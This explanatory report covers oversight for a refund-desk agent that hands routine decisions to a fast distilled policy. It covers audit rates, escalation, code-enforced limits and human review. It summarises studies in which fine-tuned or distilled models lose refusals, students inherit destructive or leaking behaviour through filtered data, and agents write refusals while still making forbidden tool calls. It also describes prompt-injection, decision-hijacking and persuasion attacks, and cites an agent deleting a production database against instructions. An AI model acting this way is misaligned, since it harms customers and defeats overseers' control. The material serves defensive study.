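Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced SafeDAgger in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Alongside a driving policy, they trained a small "safety policy" that predicts, without querying the expert, whether the driving policy's steering will differ too much from the expert's. If it predicts a large difference, the expert drives, and the program adds that situation to the training data.

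In a racing simulator, the first version of the driving policy could not drive reliably alone. With the safety policy, it completed the test perfectly, while the expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. The expert's share fell as training continued. SafeDAgger also learned faster than DAgger from the same number of examples, so the situations the safety policy picked were more useful for training than a random selection. They would not give an accurate average error rate, because they over-represent difficult situations.

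ThriftyDAgger lets the user set a budget instead of a permitted difference. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, had a robot ask a person for help in two kinds of situation:

- In novel situations, several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the data, disagree about the action.
- In risky situations, a separate model estimates a low probability that the robot will complete the task.

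With a budget of 1%, the program sets each threshold so that 1% of past situations exceed it. In a simulated task where the robot had to place a ring over a peg, the trained policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 24 for SafeDAgger. When help was available, it succeeded in all 20 attempts and averaged 1.35 requests for help per attempt, while SafeDAgger succeeded in 17 and averaged 4.00. Removing either the novelty or the risk criterion lowered unaided success to 49 in 100.

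People took about 20% of the actions in successful attempts, although each of the two criteria for requesting help had a budget of only 1%. Together, the criteria triggered requests at 1.9% of steps, and once a person took over, they kept control for a while. A company that budgets review by the number of escalations should therefore also count the steps that follow each one.

The refund desk needs to escalate steps that look novel or risky and to audit a random sample of the rest to find the errors that these triggers miss. None of these experiments establishes a standard audit rate for language-model agents. Lee and Wong propose testing rates from 1% to 30% on real requests, but their results come from a simulation.

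### From full review to a small sample

A company can derive the lowest acceptable audit rate from the loss it is willing to accept from one recurring fault. An average of 1/q faulty actions occur by the time of the first audit, so if each costs M and the company accepts a loss of B,

q = M/B.

Opening the wrong order costs $2.50 on average in the earlier example. If the desk accepts a loss of $50 per fault, it has to audit at least 5% of the steps that open orders. For a $50 payment, the formula gives 100%, and the review has to come before the payment. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, the desk should divide the required audit rate by 0.8.

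The desk could then lower its review rate as follows, separately for each kind of step:

1. The large model chooses every action, and the program records what the fast policy would have done. People judge a random sample of these choices, including some on which the models agree.
2. The company sets a maximum error rate and calculates the lowest audit rate from M/B.
3. When the betting test shows that the error rate is below the maximum, the fast policy begins to act, and the large model audits every action afterwards. Steps whose M/B is 100% or more stay under review before the action.
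4. The desk restarts the test with audits of live actions, because the fast policy now reaches situations that the large model's choices did not produce.
5. Each time the live test succeeds, the desk lowers the audit rate by one stage, but not below M/B or 1%. It stays at each stage for at least a week, so that the sample includes weekends.

The table applies this to the 13,000 daily actions that are not payment decisions. It assumes a maximum error rate of 0.3% and a true rate of 0.1%. At these rates, the betting test typically needs about 3,700 audits.

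| Share audited | Audits a day | Cost a day | Typical time to pass the test | Faulty actions by the first audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13,000 | $156.00 | 0.3 days | 1 |
| 20% | 2,600 | $31.20 | 1.4 days | 5 |
| 5% | 650 | $7.80 | 5.7 days | 20 |
| 1% | 130 | $1.56 | 28 days | 100 |

CUSUM runs at every stage. The desk returns to full review of the affected steps if any of these things happen:

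- CUSUM raises an alarm.
- An audit finds an error that cost more than the company's accepted loss.
- The company changes the fast policy, its instructions or its list of options.
- The share of novel or escalated steps rises sharply, for example after the shop launches a product.
- Checks by people show that the large model is catching fewer errors than before.

After such a return, the betting test starts again at $1 and uses only new audits, because the old ones describe conditions that may no longer hold. Lowering the rate should be harder than raising it, or the desk may keep switching between high and low rates. ThriftyDAgger uses a similar safeguard: the robot asks for help when its estimated risk is among the highest 1% of past situations, but takes back control only when the risk is below the median and its proposed action is close to the person's.

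## Does the fast policy keep the large model's safety behaviour?

A fast policy may not refuse, ask or stop when the large model would. A policy that copies the large model's actions learns little about when not to act, and in several experiments, training on harmless work made models more likely to carry out harmful requests. Unwanted traits can also pass from one model to another through harmless-looking data, although this happens less reliably.

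### What the logs leave out

Suppose the refund desk's large model refuses a request, asks for missing information or stops to call a person in 20 of its 20,000 daily steps. A training set of 10,000 logged steps would then contain about ten such cases. A fast policy that never did any of these things could still match the large model on 99.9% of the logged steps, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly show that the behaviour was missing.

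Preparing the data can remove even those ten. The recipe by Belcak and colleagues leaves out calls that interact directly with the user, which would include questions to the customer. They also suggest keeping only examples from workflows that succeeded, which may exclude requests the large model refused if refusals count as failures. A developer can avoid this by logging "ask the customer", "decline" and "hand over to a person" as ordinary actions, and by adding more cases in which they are right. *DART* (2026) reports that a student model learned its teacher's reasoning but not its safety behaviour, and suggests that explicit task knowledge may transfer more easily than unwritten limits.

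The large model may also be less cautious in its actions than in conversation. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open language models matching harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to a forbidden tool call, depending on the model. Safety reminders in the instructions lowered the rate from 37% to 11% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Newer models may do better, but a fast policy trained on logs of their actions would learn whatever weakness remains.

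### A model that has to choose

A decision model that must pick an option can decline only if declining is one of the options. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) gave decision models lists with no correct option. Jev and Liquid d1 chose an option every time, with an average confidence of 0.49 to 0.87 depending on the model and the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, however, can refuse a question and return no probabilities.

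Adding a "none of these" option does not always solve the problem. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) gave Jev three candidate answers and a "None" option. The candidates included the right answer in some cases but not in others.

| Task | Chose the right answer when it was listed | Chose "None" when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sums such as a + b − c | 99% | 7% |
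| Purchase totals | 94% | 24% |
| Stock levels | 99% | 11% |
| Refund policy | 100% | 100% |
| Logical eligibility | 100% | 100% |

For 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641, Jev accepted 639 from a list that also offered 642 and 644. When the input stated the correct result, Jev rejected every list that contained only wrong answers. When each candidate was presented as a separate yes/no question, Jev rejected all three in 99% of the arithmetic cases.

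Even when it chose a wrong answer, the probability it gave to "None" helped show that the right answer was missing. The researchers used separate problems to set a threshold for this probability, then rejected the whole list whenever the probability reached the threshold. The share of lists without the right answer that were correctly rejected rose from 7% to 79%, while accuracy on lists that included it fell only from 99% to 97%.

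The refund-policy result is encouraging, but the refund desk should still calculate amounts in code. It also needs its own tests of when to hold back, since most of Jev's errors in Wu and Lim's earlier experiment concerned authority or missing information. Adding an option can also affect existing thresholds. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), every added option changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival, so a developer who adds "decline" should retest the whole list.

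### How harmless training weakens refusals

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ordinary web or programming tasks. They then measured how often the models completed useful tasks and how often they carried out or refused harmful ones. The table shows each rate before and after training.

| Model and training | Useful tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
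|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o mini, programming | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, programming | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model carried out more harmful tasks after training. Part of the increase may reflect skill, since a model that has learned to use websites can also complete more harmful tasks on them. But Llama's refusals fell from 32% to 8%, which shows that it also became more willing to do them. Refusals commonly fell after training, though they rose slightly for two models.

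Before training, all of Llama's refusals in the web test began with "I cannot". After training, the model was much more likely to start its answers with words that begin an action. When Hahm and colleagues started every answer with "I can't", the model refused all the harmful web tasks, but it completed only 10% of the useful ones instead of 22%. They then used an automatic search to find better opening phrases, which raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on programming tasks, and reduced useful performance by about 1.8%.

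A fast policy that returns only an action writes no answer that could start with such a phrase. The label readout described earlier can even hide a refusal, because it ignores any probability the model gives to words other than the labels, such as the beginning of "I cannot". A developer who runs the model could record this probability and escalate steps where it is high, though this would need testing.

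Later studies found similar losses when one model copied another. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that copying a teacher on harmless tasks weakened students' refusals across several model families. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a student that had copied a medical model gave unsafe answers to 43 of 50 harmful prompts, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the student's original model. Retraining a fast policy on its own output is also a risk. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that repeating this kind of training can weaken safety even when the data is harmless.

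Developers can train refusals deliberately. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, even harmless requests, but its students did not refuse harmless requests excessively. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text. This also reduced harmful tool calls in the models that still used tools normally, though some harmful calls remained. But *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became less safe after copying another model's refusals, so the developer has to test the retrained policy's actions.

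### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data with no apparent connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, have it continue lists of random numbers, and train a student model on only the numbers from its output. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before this training.

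The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model, the network both started from. Nief and colleagues found that it occurred when they trained a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. Changing the prompt also weakened it. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when given the same standard instructions as in training, and in 13% without those instructions.

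Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested the effect on agents:

1. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks where deletion was the right action.
2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as producing reports.
3. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a destructive word or tool.
4. They trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining plans.
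5. They gave this student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a milder action.

They also trained a control student on plans from a teacher that had learned reversible actions in the same format.

| Model | Chose a destructive action first, when writing a plan | Destroyed something, when acting over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
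| Control student | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The effect varied greatly across three training runs, in which the student chose destruction first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of cases. When the student was a Qwen model instead, it averaged 25.5% over three runs, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen, but one run was below the original's rate. A shared base model therefore seems to strengthen the effect but may not be essential. When the task clearly forbade destruction, nearly all versions of the students still destroyed something at most 3% of the time.

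Having a language model search each of the filtered plans for destructive intent did not make the students safer. It removed only one of 1,200 plans, and the students were trained on the rest. Dang and colleagues could not find what passed the trait to the students. One possibility is the earlier filter, which removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans and so changed which tasks remained.

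Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found a similar result with a larger student and a teacher from another model family. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 sequences of tool calls without any reasoning, some of them harmful, and Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. In a test where the agent could leak confidential information, the leak rate rose from 4.6% to 24.9%. When the harmful actions were removed from the training data, the rate was still 24.6%. Training on sequences that were harmless from the start raised it to 15.5%, so more than half of the increase occurred without any harmful intent in the training data. In a separate set of tests for scheming, the rate stayed at zero.

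A student can also inherit a weakness in its teacher's refusals. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed refusals inside a teacher, had it answer harmless questions, and trained a student from the same base model on those answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the most heavily altered teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%, while a student of the unaltered teacher complied with 6%. With Llama-2-7B, the student inherited almost none of the weakness until the teacher was badly compromised.

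How much of this applies to a fast policy depends on how the company obtained it:

- A small language model trained on the desk's logs can lose refusals as Hahm and colleagues' models did. It is more likely to pick up hidden traits if it shares a base model with the large model.
- A small classifier trained from scratch has no refusals to lose and no shared base model. It can still copy any preference that shows in the recorded actions.
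- A rented model such as Jev has not trained on the desk's logs, so they cannot change its behaviour. The company has to test the behaviour its provider gave it.

The experiments on hidden traits used text or whole sequences of tool calls. A single action label contains much less information, so it is probably less able to transmit a hidden trait. The list of options also limits the harm, since a policy that can only look up orders and apply return rules cannot leak a document. For the refund desk, a policy that never learned to stop is therefore a more likely problem than a hidden trait.

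### Hostile text in the input

A customer's message or a web page may contain instructions meant to redirect an agent. Because a decision model only chooses among fixed options, these instructions cannot make it write out an account number or private data, but they can still push it towards a harmful option. If a language model fills in the payment details or writes the reply, as in the τ-bench agents, the instructions may also mislead that model.

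*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested Jev on 510 cases in which a tool's result contained a planted instruction. In the main version, Jev could choose the attacker's action or one of two others, and it chose the attacker's in nine cases, or 1.8%. The attack was less effective when the planted text told Jev to ignore earlier instructions. The success rate rose to 3.5% when a program rewrote the planted text up to 24 times, using Jev's probabilities to see which versions worked best. A company should therefore not show these probabilities to outsiders.

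*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates. It placed four kinds of injected text in the data, and in 46% of cases at least one of them made Jev answer wrongly. For five other decision models, the figure ranged from 17% to 67%. These attacks named a wrong answer directly, and many of the tasks were judgements about text rather than choices of action, which may explain much of the difference.

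The type of decision also mattered when Lan and colleagues reworded or altered the text without adding an instruction. They counted only altered versions that two other models still answered correctly. At least one of these versions changed Jev's decision in 3% of tool choices, compared with 74% of judgements about whether a review was positive. The decision to look up an order is therefore probably harder to manipulate than a judgement about whether a complaint is serious.

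An attacker may be able to change a model's decision without giving it an instruction. In *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026), persuasive comments that contained no new facts reversed 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions. The attacker could try up to 100 queries per case and see the probabilities, so an ordinary customer would probably succeed less often. Five other models changed 47% to 67% of their decisions.

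Their defence queries the model again without the outsiders' text and accepts a changed decision only if the model reaches it from trusted information alone. This blocked every attack they tested and needed at most one extra query. The refund desk could use the customer's message only to find the order, then decide whether to pay based on the order, the warehouse scan and the return rule. But sometimes the customer is the only source of a fact, such as that a dress arrived torn. The program would then have to escalate the case, because removing the customer's report doesn't show whether it is true.

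A screen for planted instructions can help, but how well it works depends on the model. When Li hid attacks inside ordinary documents, Jev detected 91% to 93% of the attacks and raised no false alarms on clean documents. The open model Laya detected only about half of the attacks.

### A number instead of reasons

After a wrong refund, a reviewer might find that the large model wrote "the return period starts on the order date" when it should start on delivery. The reviewer would then know what to correct, but a fast policy's record might contain only a probability of 0.97 for "pay".

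A model's written text doesn't always match what it does, though. Nawal and colleagues gave seven open models harmful requests and a tool for opening web pages. In 33.6% of the cases where a model used the tool, it also wrote a refusal, so a reviewer who read only the text would have thought it had declined. The test covered the models' visible replies, not their private reasoning.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* reports that Jev had every tested fact right in 73% of its wrong decisions. If a developer asked Jev further yes/no questions about what it had understood, the answers would therefore often be correct but not explain the mistake. The developer may learn more by removing or changing one fact and asking for the decision again, to see which facts affect the choice.

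Such tests are practical because the answers are cheap and stable. Willison argues that testing matters even more for decision models because they give no reasons, and notes that thousands of trials can cost only a few cents. At Li's average of 759 tokens per decision, a million tests would cost about $32. When Li repeated 1,080 decisions a day later, five of Jev's answers changed.

For a narrow task, the company may be able to test every possible input. Suppose a return decision depends on five product rules, 40 possible delays, two scan results, four payment methods and ten price bands. That makes 16,000 combinations, which Jev could process for about 51 cents. GPT-6 Sol would cost $192 at 1.2 cents per call, and its answers might vary between runs. Once the company has checked all the answers, it could store them in a table and stop using a model for that decision.

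The company can't test every message that a customer might write, but it can write several hundred cases in which the right action is to refuse, ask or stop. If the fast policy made no errors on 300 randomly chosen cases, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it fails to hold back in fewer than about 1% of similar cases. Once somebody has written and labelled the cases, each run with Jev would cost about a cent, so the company could repeat the test after every change.

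## What oversight remains when the large model no longer acts by default?

A company that lets a fast policy act by default still has several ways to control it, besides the monitors and audits described earlier. Each can fail:

| Layer | What it can do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits enforced in code | Stop a forbidden action, whichever model chose it | They allow a wrong action that the rules permit |
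| Large model as exception handler | Take over steps that the fast policy escalates | It never receives the confident errors, or continues from one |
| Large model as maintainer | Improve the fast policy's instructions and inputs | It works only on the problems that reach it |
| Upkeep | Retrain the policy or return to an older arrangement | It comes after the damage |
| People | Approve exceptional actions and answer for the system | They approve without reading, or can no longer do the task |

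### Limits that no model can change

A rule written in a prompt works only if the model follows it. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and describes a programming agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. The refund desk could tell its fast policy never to pay more than $50 without approval, but the limit is firm only if the payment program itself blocks unapproved payments above that amount.

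A cap on the size of each refund limits the loss from one mistake, but limiting the loss from a repeated mistake also requires a cap on how many refunds are paid in a given period. Suppose 600 of the desk's 1,000 daily requests deserve a refund, and a fault makes the fast policy approve all 1,000. A cap of 700 refunds a day would stop the fault only after about 280 wrong refunds. If requests arrive evenly around the clock, the desk normally pays 25 refunds an hour. Pausing after 35 refunds in any hour would stop the fault after at most about 14 wrong ones, though a busy hour would sometimes trigger the pause too. Neither cap would detect a fault that pays the wrong customers at the usual rate.

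The desk can also have the program hold payments until the evening, so that GPT-6 Sol can review all 1,000 payment decisions for $12 before any money leaves. This costs the same as escalating them, but no customer waits for the model during the conversation. Because the payment could still be stopped, the reply must not promise the customer that the money is on its way.

For the most serious actions, the program can require approval every time. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) scores each action's impact as a weighted sum of how irreversible it is, how much it could affect and how sensitive its data are. An action above a set score needs a single-use approval that covers only that action with those exact details, so approval of a $50 refund to one account cannot authorise a payment to another. The program also limits irreversible actions in each session and forbids certain combinations, such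 as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company.

To test these limits, Muruaga inserted an attacker's tool call into the agent's run, as if the model were fully compromised. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the limits and in none with them. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the user's real task. The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. In another test, removing one pair raised successful data theft from 0% to 39.9%. The limits lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval, and by 13.9 points when the program refused everything that needed approval.

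### Sapien: rules that depend on earlier actions

Whether a payment is right often depends on what the agent has already read. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A simple list of permitted tools has to include sending money, so it would allow any amount to anyone. Sapien can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount that appeared in last week's results. It works as follows:

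1. A language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for the task. It does not read emails or web pages at this stage, since they could contain hostile instructions.
2. The policy sets out which sequences of tool calls are allowed. Short pieces of code compare the details of each call with the results of earlier ones.
3. The program checks every call before execution. If no allowed sequence includes it, the program refuses it and tells the agent why.
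4. If the task depends on something the agent has not read yet, such as a to-do list, the policy contains a gap. The language model fills the gap once the agent has fetched the list.

Code cannot check some conditions, such as whether an email summarises a document faithfully. For these, the policy can send a narrow yes/no question to a language model.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker controlled the agent completely, then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a set of short tasks, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83% to 87% for a list of permitted tools. On the longer tasks of Toolathlon, it ruled out 65%, compared with 32% for the list. Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without any policy. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning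 of a text, such as false statements in a file that the agent was supposed to write. Others succeeded because the policy was looser than necessary. In one case, a misspelt parameter name left the real parameter unrestricted.

Writing a policy took 43 to 100 seconds per short task, longer than a whole refund, while the checks in code took less than a millisecond. The refund desk could avoid the delay because its task is always the same kind. Somebody could write and review one policy in advance:

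- The agent opens an order that belongs to this customer.
- It reads the warehouse scan for that order.
- It pays at most once, to the original card, and no more than the price of the scanned items.

This would prevent an early payment, a second payment or an invented amount, but it would still allow a full refund where the return rule grants only half. Sapien also does not determine whether a permitted payment needs a person's confirmation. Tiffany and colleagues leave that to a separate layer.

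### Why retries weaken some checks

Refusing an action and letting the agent try again is safe when the rule is exact, but not when the check is sometimes wrong. If a check wrongly accepts a share α of bad actions, and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of k bad proposals is

1 − (1 − α)^k.

With α at 5%, ten attempts raise the risk to 40%. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose certifying the whole set of permitted actions before the model chooses. The agent is then no more likely to execute an unsafe action than the set is to contain one, whichever model chooses. This suits decision models well because the program already gives them a list of options.

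The guarantee still holds if the fast policy is retrained or replaced, provided that the agent cannot bypass the check and a certified fallback takes over when the policy proposes an action outside the set. But the guarantee depends on what the check can observe. Suppose the records look identical whether the courier or the customer tore a dress. Wan and colleagues' result implies that a check which allows at most 5% of undeserved refunds can also allow at most 5% of deserved ones. The desk needs more information, such as a photograph taken at delivery, or a person who can ask what happened, because a stricter rule cannot tell the two cases apart.

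### Why a small model is not a simple controller

Control engineers have long used components they could not verify. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller when the system approaches a dangerous state.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Bubble sort is slow, but engineers can prove that it is correct. They let a faster, unverified program sort the items first, while a verified program prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items and checks that the result is in order. If the fast program fails or takes too long, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller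 uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

In a Simplex design, the fast policy would be the component that needs guarding, not the simple controller, even though it is smaller than the large model. Sha measures complexity by how many states engineers still have to check, so a long program has no remaining complexity once they have verified it. A model with 4 billion parameters is small beside GPT-6 Sol, but nobody has verified its answer to every message a customer might write.

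The large model isn't a verified fallback either, so escalating to it may well reduce errors but can't guarantee a correct action. At the refund desk, the trusted parts could be the payment rules and the table of 16,000 checked answers from the earlier example. A safe fallback would be to hold the refund and queue the case for a person. This works because a refund can wait, but an aircraft can't stop in flight and needs a different fallback.

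*GURU* (2026) describes an engineering system that follows this pattern. Learned agents make proposals, validated solvers are the trusted tier, and a rules engine decides between them. The pattern is harder to apply where no solver can find the right answer. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) notes that Simplex-style protections usually enforce formal limits, while its own checks for mistakes of meaning remain probabilistic. For example, the desk can guarantee that no refund exceeds the price of the order, but it can't guarantee that every customer who gets a refund deserved one.

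### Handing over a half-finished task

Suppose the fast policy opens the wrong order with high confidence at step 3, then has low confidence about the return rule at step 11. If the program asks the large model only which rule applies to an order delivered 40 days ago, the large model can answer correctly and the desk will still refund the wrong order, because the large model was not asked to check the earlier steps.

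The large model therefore needs more than the current question. A useful handover would contain:

- the customer's original message
- every action so far, with the tool's actual result and the model that chose it
- any action that the agent cannot undo
- the reason for the escalation
- options for going back, such as opening another order.

A summary by the fast policy is a poor substitute for the full log, because it can repeat the policy's mistake. Yang and colleagues found in tests that a large model can spot most outdated summaries when it can compare them with the full log. The desk could also have the program re-check the order number against the customer's message at every handover, so that the large model does not have to find a mismatch itself.

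A handover can make an agent's own choice look like the user's instruction. Anthropic describes this problem in Claude Code, where an agent that is delegated a task by another agent receives it as if the user had written it, so everything in it appears authorised. Auto mode's classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, while it is still recognisable as the first agent's idea, and reviews the second agent's actions before its results go back. At the refund desk, the record should likewise show that "refund $50" was the fast policy's proposal, not the company's decision.

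There is little direct evidence on how much bad handovers harm performance. In *Think Once, Act Fast*, an agent that escalated its uncertain choices solved far fewer of the unfamiliar crafting tasks than either of its models did alone. Handovers may be part of the reason, because crafting uses up materials and the model that takes over has to work with what the other has left. In the household games, where an agent can usually put an object back, the same agent did about as well as its large model alone. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of handovers, so the crafting result may have another cause.

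The program must also handle cases where nobody can take over. Claude Code's auto mode stops and prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process.

### JevRSI: the large model as maintainer

The reusable aids mentioned earlier come from JevRSI, the system that *Think Once, Act Fast* introduces. The large model chooses no actions and writes the aids while the decision model carries on with its tasks. Neither model's weights change. The aids are of three kinds:

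- A procedure is a short written rule. After the decision model tried to examine an alarm clock without switching on the lamp, the large model wrote a procedure about the light, which later helped with a CD.
- A memory program labels the situation after each step, so that the agent has a record of where it has been and what it has done. In a grid game, one such program recorded that the agent was already carrying the red key.
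- A prediction program, or "world model", estimates what each available action would do and adds this to the option's description. In the crafting game, it showed that making one item would use up three units of material.

The program tests some of the aids before using them. A memory program must run without errors on the recorded task. A new prediction program must get at least 60% of its checkable predictions about past steps right, and a revision may lower accuracy by no more than two percentage points. After three failed tasks in a row, the program stops using a procedure or memory program until the large model revises it.

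The table shows success on unfamiliar tasks:

| Agent | Household (ALFWorld) | Grid (BabyAI) | Crafting (TextCraft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 37% | 34% | 22% |
| Jev with DeepSeek's aids | 61% | 40% | 23% |
| StartLux-27B alone | 46% | 40% | 63% |
| StartLux-27B with DeepSeek's aids | 86% | 69% | 64% |
| DeepSeek choosing every action | 83% | 92% | 62% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol choosing every action | 96% | 100% | 82% |

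The aids nearly doubled StartLux's success in the household and brought it level with DeepSeek. On the grid, they closed only about half the gap between the two. GPT-6.1 Sol was the best agent but often a weaker maintainer. On the grid tasks, it started only 10 rounds of work on aids for StartLux, compared with 49 for DeepSeek and 67 for Qwen3.8-27B, and StartLux solved 55% of the unfamiliar tasks. Jev did slightly worse at crafting with Sol's aids than with none.

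The most important aid varied by task. With Qwen as maintainer, removing the memory programs lowered StartLux's success on household tasks by 16 to 18 points. Removing the predictions lowered success on familiar types of grid task from 64% to 37%.

The decision models kept most of their speed, averaging 0.08 to 0.58 seconds per choice, compared with 2 to 16 seconds for the large models. The largest reported saving was on familiar types of crafting task, where JevRSI matched GPT-6.1 Sol's 100% success for $0.36 instead of $5.38. However, StartLux alone also solved all of those tasks, so the saving cannot be attributed to the aids.

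JevRSI's main weakness as oversight is how it selects cases for review. Its buffer collects only decisions with confidence below 0.5 and a few steps around them. The refund desk's 56 daily confident errors all have confidence above 0.95, so one would reach the large model only if it happened to fall within a few steps of an uncertain decision.

When the result of an action contradicts the prediction program, the large model also reviews the prediction after the task, regardless of confidence. This can catch a confident error that has a surprising result, such as when the program predicts that opening an order will show the dress the customer mentioned, but the page shows a pair of boots. But if the fast policy applies the wrong return rule and the customer receives the amount the program predicted, nothing triggers a review. Even when a review is triggered, it comes too late to help that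 customer, and the large model corrects the prediction program, which may not be what went wrong.

The refund desk could add errors found in its random audits to the buffer, so that the large model also works on mistakes made with high confidence. It would also need a better measure of success, because JevRSI's games show whether the agent has won, whereas a refund can look complete and still be wrong. A person should therefore approve any new procedure that affects payments.

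### Keeping the system up to date

A fast policy trained on last year's refunds will keep applying last year's rules. The company has to treat changes around the policy as seriously as changes to the policy itself:

| What changed | What can go wrong | What to do before the fast policy acts again |
|---|---|---|
| A tool or its options | The policy picks an option whose meaning has changed, or a limit no longer covers the right field | Compare every limit with the new tool, and test the new list of options |
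| A return rule | The policy follows old examples | Send the affected steps to the large model, then relabel the examples and retrain |
| The large model | Escalation thresholds and training examples reflect the old model | Measure the new model's errors and set the thresholds again |
| The fast policy | Its confidence has a different meaning | Repeat the stored tests, including cases where it should hold back |

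A company that rents a decision model should also ask whether the provider can replace it without notice, and stay on one version if the service allows it.

Good records let a company find the damage. In Muruaga's design, the program logs each action with its details, who or what requested it, and the version of the rules. Each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry, so later changes can be detected. The program refuses any action it cannot record. The refund desk should also log the fast policy's version, its options and their probabilities, the threshold, and any aids the policy received. If version 12 turns out to misread gift cards, the company can list the affected customers.

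Going back to version 11 helps if the new version caused the fault, but not if the shop has since changed its rules. The company therefore needs to be able to return every step to the large model, which stops further errors by the fast policy but does not recover money already paid. At the refund desk, this would more than triple both the daily cost and the number of calls to GPT-6 Sol, so the provider's usage limits must allow the extra calls. The company can keep this option working by letting Sol handle a random 1% of refunds from start to finish, which would add about $1.64 to the daily cost and supply new training examples.

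### People as the last check

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. This happens, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises, because operators are left with the hardest tasks, get little practice in the skills those tasks require, and have to monitor the process, which people do badly over long periods.

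All three problems would affect the refund desk. Its staff would deal with torn dresses and suspected fraud but no longer see the ordinary refunds that teach them what a suspicious one looks like. A new employee might never learn to tell the difference. The large model keeps its skills without practice because its weights stay the same, but a person who has to take over from both models may be out of practice. Each week, the company could have every employee handle some ordinary refunds without help.

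Approving actions all day is a poor substitute for doing them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission requests and that people stop paying close attention. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervision wears down the abilities it needs, and recommend rotating supervisors and training them to recognise fatigue. Experienced users seem to approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often, according to Anthropic data cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

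*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent. In a simulation, 113 people without a software background supervised 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task.

| Arrangement | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the user was asked |
|---|---|---|
| The user decides on every action | 60% | 40% |
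| A model allows some actions and the user decides on the rest | 54% | 46% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 40% | 67% |

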